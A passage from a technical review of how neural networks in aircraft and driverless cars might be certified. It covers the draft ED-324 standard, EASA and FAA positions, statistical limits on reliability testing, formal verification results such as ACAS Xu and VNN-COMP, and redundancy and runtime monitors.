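However, Rushby's preferred rationale for conventional assurance, that the evidence supports a claim of perfection, is hard to apply to neural networks. Few people would claim that a network is perfect if it gets 2% of its test cases wrong. They could claim that the whole system is perfect if its other parts catch every dangerous error, but then the argument depends much less on evidence about the network itself.

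### The draft standard

The joint committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, uses the same W-shaped process. Like EASA, the committee defines a machine-learning constituent as one or more models plus the data processing they need. System engineers can then treat it as a single unit. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be only part of a single piece.

Within the constituent, separate processes cover requirements, data, model design, validation and verification. Developers validate the requirements by checking that they are right, and verify that the datasets and the model meet them. The existing software and hardware standards apply again once developers start to implement the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must check after integration whether the implemented model matches the trained one, since they cannot check this on the individual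 items.

SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft to the FAA in August 2025, when the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The draft covered only supervised learning and models that do not change in service, and it left out information security and human factors. The number of objectives depended on the effect of a failure, as in DO-178C.

The presentation treated a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. It also equated safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Together, these statements imply that a model can be correct even if it gives some wrong answers, as long as it does not exceed the accepted error rate. The model's safety then depends on the threshold, which a system engineer has to justify.

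### EASA's 2026 proposal

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment in June 2026. The 2024 issue concentrated on supervised learning. The new one adds reinforcement learning, in which a program practises a task and receives rewards for good results, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit knowledge base. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

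These additions change what developers have to check. A reinforcement learner has no labelled examples, so developers check its practice scenarios instead of a dataset. For symbolic AI, they check the knowledge base. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor who can't trace an output to a rule can at least confirm that the system produced it within the declared conditions. According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

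A declared domain is a weak replacement for traceability because it helps only when the aircraft leaves the domain, for example by flying into heavier snow than the designers allowed for. It doesn't help with faults inside the domain. With traceability, if the horn program silences the horn above 200 knots, the missing trace exposes the fault even if the aircraft is well within its normal conditions.

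The essay also mentions a cautious move toward accepting off-the-shelf models, including large language models. The 2024 issue already had rules for buying a trained model. The buyer prepares only a test set and relies on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives. If the documentation falls short, the buyer must meet those objectives itself. The buyer must also identify and deactivate any functions it does not need. This is feasible in ordinary code, where an unused function occupies particular lines, but in a neural network the same weights may serve both wanted and unwanted functions, so the buyer may not be able to deactivate the unwanted ones separately.

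### The FAA's objection

The FAA participates in the joint committee, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table gives invented examples for a sign detector.

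| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Misses at most 2% of signs in the test data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Finds signs at 10 to 75 metres, and reports a fault if the lens is covered |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model is in use | Misses at most 3.5% of signs in service |
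| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 3.5% limit holds with 99% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | A 5% change in brightness does not change the answer |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The data include every combination of distance and weather |

Most of these have a close counterpart among EASA's objectives, so an applicant could use much of the same evidence for both agencies. The agencies disagree about which evidence should matter most. A good argument for the FAA's view is that a team can document every step and still end up with a bad model. The National Research Council's committee made a similar criticism of process standards for conventional software. But there, process evidence is closely tied to the product, because reviewers read the code and compare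 it with its requirements. In learning assurance, they review data and training records, which are much more loosely linked to any particular behaviour of the model.

EASA gives training more weight, arguing in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it (EASA, 2026). The limits of test sets support this to some extent. When there are too few tests to establish anything about rare cases, good data and careful training are among the few remaining reasons to expect the model to handle them correctly.

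The FAA's list also has a gap, because it defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain. In conventional certification, an unintended function is any behaviour that is not in the requirements. If snow is within the domain and the detector has learned to ignore signs in front of snow, the misses count as intended behaviour under the FAA's definition. They would appear only as part of the expected error, and nobody would have to explain them.

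Neither agency yet has the in-service results to settle the matter. DO-178C has a long safety record, though nobody knows how much the standard contributed to it. In 2024, EASA described operational experience with learning assurance as still limited, and some methods for the most critical uses did not yet exist.

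## Testing and service experience as a substitute for understanding

Learning assurance gives reviewers a measured error rate but little insight into the design. Developers could try to make up for this by running the finished system for a very long time and counting its failures. This doesn't require looking at the weights, and the method is the same for a network as for conventional code. The amount of failure-free running needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

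### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). Testers want *T* to be so long that a system this bad, or worse, would rarely get through. For confidence *C*, they set the chance of getting through to 1 − *C* and solve for *T*:

*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last about three times the average time between failures at the tolerable rate. The table applies this to the FAA's targets.

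| Grade of failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A determined manufacturer could meet the target for major failures this way, but not the one for catastrophic failures. These figures also apply only if the system doesn't fail during the test. One failure raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.7.

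*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour, day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on that measure.

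In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet of that size is realistic, but its cars would already be in public use, and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence built up.

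### Attempts to shorten the test

Two papers on conventional software from the early 1990s examined whether better statistical methods could avoid such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) first looked at extrapolation, in which programmers test a program, fix each bug they find, and project the falling failure rate into the future. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

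*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. It cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

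Butler and Finelli then considered redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the aircraft follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers may make the same mistake, and testing cannot rule out the resulting joint failures at such low rates. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal any. Engineers who then assumed independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

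The calculations of test length follow mathematically from their assumptions. Butler and Finelli also argue, but do not prove, that no other statistical model will solve the problem. They accept that someone might still find a formula that needs only moderate testing.

Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely. For the same flight target, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.1 million years for a program that handles ten inputs per second. For a program that handles one input a day, the expected time falls to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that never allowed safety software to be credited with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 demands handled without failure would support that figure with 95% confidence.

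Conventional software has never passed a billion-hour test before certification either. Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation for requiring a very low probability of failure but accepting good practice that could not show the requirement was met. Rejecting a neural network only because its developers lack a billion-hour test would therefore be inconsistent. The comparison depends on the other evidence the developers have.

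### How evidence about the design enters the calculation

A confidence of 95% here means that a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the system meets the target. To get that probability, an assessor must estimate how likely the system is to meet the target before seeing the results, then use Bayesian inference to update the estimate with them.

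Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a test can establish for someone who starts with almost no knowledge of the system. After *t* hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, the assessor must start with a strong belief that the system is reliable. In one example, the assessor gives the system a 46% chance of surviving that long before the test, and the 1,000 hours without failure raise it only to 50%.

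Evidence about the design and development process can justify a strong prior belief, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify one this strong. If the only evidence about a development method is that it succeeded in *n* out of *n* projects, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure on the next project is one in twelve.

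*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) favours treating good practice as evidence that software is perfect, as Rushby does, rather than as evidence that it has a particular low failure rate.

People can rarely justify a complete set of prior probabilities, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a belief they can defend and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment of this kind of reasoning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to driverless cars, which can be expected to fail occasionally.

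Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate *p*. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to a rate just above *p*. The odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers start at 9 to 1, and *n* miles without a death multiply them by:

e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. The table gives the result for other starting points.

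| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 480 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the test to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but a single death makes the test longer than it would be without that evidence. Zhao and colleagues also assume a lowest possible death rate, for example one in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. With that rate and 90% prior confidence, one death during the test raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with about 435 million without any prior belief. The requirement is higher because the conservative method has to allow for the possibility that the assessor's 90% referred to an almost perfect car, and a death is strong evidence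 against the car being almost perfect.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. For a network-based car, much of the design evidence would therefore concern parts other than the network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make road testing feasible, but only for people who already have relatively high confidence in the car.

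### What the calculation assumes

All these results assume that test conditions match service conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. For example, a sign detector that passed a long test in summer could still fail in snow.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. A thousand hours on one route in the same weather may provide little more evidence than the first few. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. In its driverless-car example, observing some failures can, counterintuitively, allow confidence in an acceptable failure rate to approach certainty. This is because scattered failures give some information about how the results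 depend on each other, while an unbroken run of successes may come from nearly identical tests.

Finally, the system must not change. Even in conventional code, a repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long failure-free run after the repair can restore confidence. Retraining a neural network is a larger change because it may alter every weight. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover about 22 million miles a year. If developers retrained the network every three months, each version would accumulate 5.5 million miles, or 2% of the 275 million it needs.

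Some of the evidence gathered before a change may still count. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor state a belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews later methods, including one that carries evidence forward if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. Justifying that assumption requires some of the design understanding that testing was meant to replace. Engineers can show which lines of conventional code changed and what depends on them, but for a retrained network they have to rely mostly on new tests.

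### What a cheap simulator can add

Simulation can provide far more miles than roads can. According to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads by 2020 and more than 10 billion in simulation. That simulated total is 36 times the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said were needed. In simulation, developers can also stage rare dangers and repeat the same tests after each retraining.

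In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. But they warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

These doubts limit what simulated miles can show. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator omits a condition that causes one death per million miles of real driving. That possibility alone adds one expected death per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for human drivers. More simulated driving cannot reduce this risk, because the condition never arises in the simulator.

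### Credit for service history

Existing standards accept past operation as evidence. Zhao and colleagues point to "proven in use" arguments in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and in the railway standard EN 50129. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has similar provisions. DO-178C lets an applicant offer a product's service history as an alternative way to satisfy some objectives.

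One obstacle is the number of hours required. For systems in continuous use, IEC 61508 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at its lowest level and one per 100 million at its highest. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets these limits takes 300,000 and 300 million failure-free hours, respectively. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at the highest level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with it.

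A widely used product may have enough hours of service, but an assessor still has to decide which of them count. For instance, the supplier of an operating system might report millions of hours in other companies' machines. Those hours count only if the companies used the same version, relied on the same functions under similar conditions, and noticed and reported any failures.

A neural network's failures can be especially hard to notice. If a sign detector misses a sign but the pilot sees it, the failure may go unrecorded. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model of the traffic.

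A simple count of failures can also mislead. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only the total number of failures would look the same if all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data cautiously.

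A system can also fail after long reliable service. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### From a safety target to a network's error rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, derives the error rate a network may have from a safety target. Its example adapts the airport-sign system of Dmitriev and colleagues, considering only the system's warning to the crew. The crew is still expected to look for signs, so a failed warning counts as minor, with a tolerable rate of one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the system's parts and the signs encountered on a flight, which lets the detector miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

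As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The system reports the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so the system fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, this happens about once in 20,000 approaches. The system would still meet its target with a miss rate of 12.4%, but Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin and calculates that about 26,400 independent test images would be enough to check it.

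Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, though not for verifying that the finished system meets the target. Suppose a detector finds nine out of ten signs in every image of them, but never finds the tenth because there is snow behind it. Its miss rate per image is 10%, as required, but it also misses 10% of signs entirely, which is 500 times the target.

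Testers could avoid this problem by counting whole approaches instead of images. About 15,000 representative and independent approaches without a missed sign would show with 95% confidence that the target is met. Testing on this scale is feasible only because a missed sign is a minor failure. If the failure were catastrophic and the target were one in a billion approaches, testers would need three billion approaches.

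### Certifying a black box statistically

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems that does not require access to their weights. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and a range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. Testers then take images that the network classifies correctly, disturb each one at random many times, and record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to these scores and use it to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a set level. They average the results over many images and add a margin for sampling error.

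Levy and Perl report that on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, this method came within 1% of the exact probabilities in under 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. After retraining, testers can repeat the procedure. Levy and Perl also describe how the method would apply to a car's emergency braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they present this as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate.

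The method would have difficulty reaching that target. On a bell curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the average. A few thousand samples rarely include one even four standard deviations above it, so they cannot show whether the curve still fits at six. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the curve fitting, and that language models given texts with typing errors often fail the check for this. They also use Hoeffding's inequality for the final margin, so a margin of one in a billion would again require billions of billions of images.

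The choice of starting images would also hide some of the network's errors. If a network fails to recognise pedestrians with snow behind them, testers would leave those images out because they start only from images the network classifies correctly. The certificate would measure how well the network's correct answers withstand disturbances, but not how often the network is wrong on undisturbed images.

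## Bounding a network's behaviour by proof, redundancy or a monitor

Tests only sample a network's possible inputs, so even a very long test can miss a rare failure. Engineers can instead try to bound the network's behaviour, without having to know why any weight has its value. They can prove that the network never breaks a stated rule, run a second network and compare the answers, or use a simpler program to override dangerous outputs.

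### How a verifier searches for a violation

In formal verification, engineers give a verifier program the network, a range of inputs and a rule about the outputs. The verifier looks for an input in the range that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including those testers would not think to try.

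The toy warning network is small enough to verify by hand. Its two hidden nodes and its score are:

- Node 1 = 2 × descent rate − height, or zero if that is negative
- Node 2 = height − descent rate + 0.1, or zero if that is negative
- Score = 1.5 × node 1 − 2 × node 2 − 0.5, and the alarm sounds if the score is above zero

Suppose the alarm must stay silent at heights of 0.6 or more. The known false alarm, with both inputs at 1.0, breaks this rule. A verifier can find such inputs because the score is a linear formula once it has fixed which nodes are on. With both nodes on, the score is 5 × descent rate − 3.5 × height − 0.7.

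The engineers might then ask whether the rule holds at least for descent rates up to 0.5. The verifier proceeds in three steps:

1. It calculates bounds for each node. Node 2's sum is at least 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2, so this node is always on. Node 1's sum lies between −1.0 and 0.4, so this node could be on or off.
2. It splits the problem into two cases. If node 1 is on, the score is at most 5 × 0.5 − 3.5 × 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.3. If node 1 is off, the score is at most −2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.9.
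3. Neither case reaches zero, so the alarm is silent for every input in the range.

A network with 300 such nodes has 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier relies on bounds to rule out nearly all of them. But the bounds can be too loose. Suppose one node receives an input *x*, another receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. For *x* between −1 and 1, each node can reach 1, so adding the bounds gives a maximum of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the nodes are never on together, but the verifier can establish this only by splitting. In a deep network, the looseness builds up from layer to layer, so more splits are needed.

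### The ACAS Xu study

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions and speeds of two aircraft to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory for many situations and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes.

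*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked an early prototype of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden nodes. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It lets a node's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits the problem into cases on that node only after five repairs. The table shows seven of the ten properties the paper tested.

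| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Held for 1, broken by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held | 11 hours |
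| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Broken | 11 hours |

One of the two broken properties failed because the 35 networks tended to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder was far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the rule had been too strict. The other property failed because the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

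Each of these proofs concerns a single output. In flight, an advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next inputs, so a series of individually reasonable advisories could still end in a collision. Katz and colleagues left this problem to future work. A later paper, cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), examined the prototype with this feedback included and called the compressed system "unsafe" in its title.

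### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights and biases each, are now among the easier tasks. One tool, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.1 seconds on each of the first 28 ACAS Xu queries in the results. The next table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some other networks.

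| Network | Weights and biases | Queries | Rule proved | Rule broken | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
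| VGG-16, for ordinary photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone therefore does not reliably predict whether a network can be verified. The tool resolved every query about the largest network but could not resolve more than a third of those about transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose arithmetic is harder to bound. The width of the input range also matters, and some of the VGG-16 queries allowed only one pixel to change.

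The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to a taxiing aircraft. Two of the three networks recognised over 95% of German road signs in ordinary tests. The queries tested whether changing each pixel value by a small amount, from 1 to 15 units, could alter the answer for a chosen image. No tool proved, for any query, that the answer would stay the same.

The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the designers of that test had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the test would rarely expose a false proof. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool that replaces a check if nobody verifies its output.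 The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check, which would make it less important how the verifier was written.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to a language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights, to check that tiny disturbances do not change the next word it predicts. The calculation includes a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after the lower value let wrong results through. The higher factor gave no wrong results in 450 checks, but a factor chosen this way provides test evidence rather than a proof.

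### Rules that engineers can state and rules they cannot

A verifier needs a rule in mathematical form. Engineers can write one for collision avoidance because each input has a physical meaning. "Intruder directly ahead" is a range of angles, and "never clear of conflict" is a comparison between output scores. The inputs of a camera network are pixel values, so a rule such as "report a runway whenever there is one" would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a runway. The sign detector's low-level requirements lacked the same kind of definition.

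Proofs about perception therefore usually start from an image that a person has labelled. The verifier shows that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible images, which look identical to a person but are too many to test. If the labelled image shows a runway, the proof does not cover an image of the same runway taken an hour later, when the shadows have moved.

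*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) examines a more realistic change, the way an image shifts when the camera moves. Its runway example shows how much engineers have to simplify the task first. The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that verifiers could process them. They counted an image as containing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and as containing none if it covered less than one. They left out everything in between, which would include many distant runways. Like Levy and Perl, they started only from images the network had classified correctly, so the results don't cover its other errors.

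Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. One set of queries in the competition joins such a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two numbers that vary the scene. Engineers can state a rule about these inputs. Nine tools answered all 60 queries. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover snow if the generator never produces it.

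### The credit for proof in conventional software

DO-333, a supplement that RTCA and EUROCAE published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers of ordinary code replace many reviews and tests with formal proof. They must state the method's assumptions and justify that it is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. They still need some tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about a program does not cover the hardware.

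A proof does not execute the program, so it produces no structural coverage. DO-333 requires other evidence for the same purpose. Developers must show that they have proved each requirement without gaps, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program has no dead code or unintended data flows.

Proof against a complete specification rules out every unintended function that affects the output. The landing-gear horn's requirement, for example, specifies the correct output for every input, so a verifier would find the stray line that silences the horn above 200 knots and report a counterexample, such as a low aircraft with its gear up at 250 knots.

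The ten ACAS Xu properties fall well short of that. They restrict the advisories only in certain encounters, and the network may have learned any behaviour in the others. For perception, engineers have even less of a specification. A network verifier may meet DO-333's soundness requirement, but its evidence is therefore closer to a very thorough robustness test than to the proof of a whole program.

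### Two networks that check each other

The airport-sign detector is the most detailed attempt to fit a camera network into the existing standards. Dmitriev and colleagues began with a general argument that a frozen network can meet all the objectives for Level D, where the problematic objectives do not apply. The standards for electronic hardware make similar exceptions at that level, so they concluded that such systems would not need new regulations.

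They then described three versions of the detector. The first shows signs to the pilots as an aid and could be Level D. The second warns the crew or brakes automatically and could be Level C. The third would let the aircraft taxi by itself and would need Level A or B. They built the first version in one project and the second in the next.

For Level C, Dmitriev and colleagues added a second network and made it as different from the first as they could:

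| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then examines them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. A monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks classify the sign differently or if their outlines of it overlap too little. It measures overlap by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover. This ratio averaged 0.66 on the test images, and the developers set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Two outlines of equal size can therefore count as agreeing even if they share slightly less than half their area.

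This architecture has to compensate for the five objectives that the networks could not meet, including statement coverage and test coverage of the low-level requirements. It can do so only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose each network misses 2% of signs. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign in 0.04% of cases. Now suppose that one sign in 100 is hard to see, perhaps because it is dirty, and that each network misses 90% of those. Each can still have an overall miss rate of 2%, but both now miss the same sign in about 0.8% of cases, 20 times as often. The monitor does not detect these errors because the two networks' outputs agree.

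The study did not measure how often this happens. It found that the two networks draw somewhat different outlines, but they may still miss the same signs. Both were trained on images from simulators, and both sets of images follow the same list of data requirements, which names three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. If that list omits dirty signs, both networks may have been trained without any.

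Developers could test the assumption by running both networks on the same labelled images and counting joint misses. If they found none in about 7,500 independent images, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the joint-miss rate is below 0.04%. This test is feasible for a Level C function, provided the images include the hard cases. It is not feasible for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, and Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant conventional programs. EASA refuses to lower a network's assurance level because of the surrounding architecture, and so avoids relying on an independence that nobody has measured.

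### A simple program in charge of a complex one

In runtime assurance, a complex function controls the system while a separate monitor checks its behaviour. If the monitor detects a problem, it switches control to a simple fallback. ASTM International describes this pattern for aircraft in its standard F3269, which Dmitriev and colleagues plan to explore for their detector. The monitor and the fallback are ordinary programs that developers can certify under DO-178C.

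Suppose a neural network uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and the aircraft must not cross the line before a runway without permission. A monitor compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport and applies the brakes if the aircraft gets too close to the line. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. It travels another 5 metres if the monitor takes half a second to react, and the satellite position may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to be set to respond when the measured distance to the line is 35 metres.

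An auditor can follow the 35-metre figure back to the speed, the brakes, the delay and the accuracy of the position. The auditor can also check that every line of the monitor's code traces to a requirement and that its tests cover every condition. None of this depends on the network. Whatever path the network proposes, the aircraft will not cross the line as long as the monitor and the brakes work. The requirement to understand the design now applies to the monitor, which is small enough for developers to understand. Boeing applied similar reasoning when it redesigned MCAS with a fixed limit on stabiliser movement.

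The monitor prevents only the hazard its designers anticipated. It would not stop the aircraft from hitting a fuel truck, because the truck is not on the map. The safety engineers need a monitor for every dangerous thing the network could do, so the monitors will not cover any hazard the engineers miss in their analysis.

### A safety net made of known errors

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use a monitor that contains the correct answers. They work with two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Each has a table of the correct advisory for every point on a grid of situations.

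The researchers first trained networks to reproduce the tables. They then ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory for each point where the network's answer was wrong. In operation, the system first checks whether the current situation is among these stored points. If it is, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
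| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks (MiB) | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Size of the error list (MiB) | 1.54 | 221.40 |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit in the memory of a current flight computer, which the researchers put at 512 megabytes, and both produce advisories far faster than the one per second that the standards require. The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. Worse networks only make the error list longer, so even a very bad network would be safe in this sense, though it would save little memory.

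The researchers trained and tested the network on the same data, which would normally invalidate the test. It is valid here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive. The network therefore does not need to generalise, and its generalisation error, which EASA requires developers to bound, is zero.

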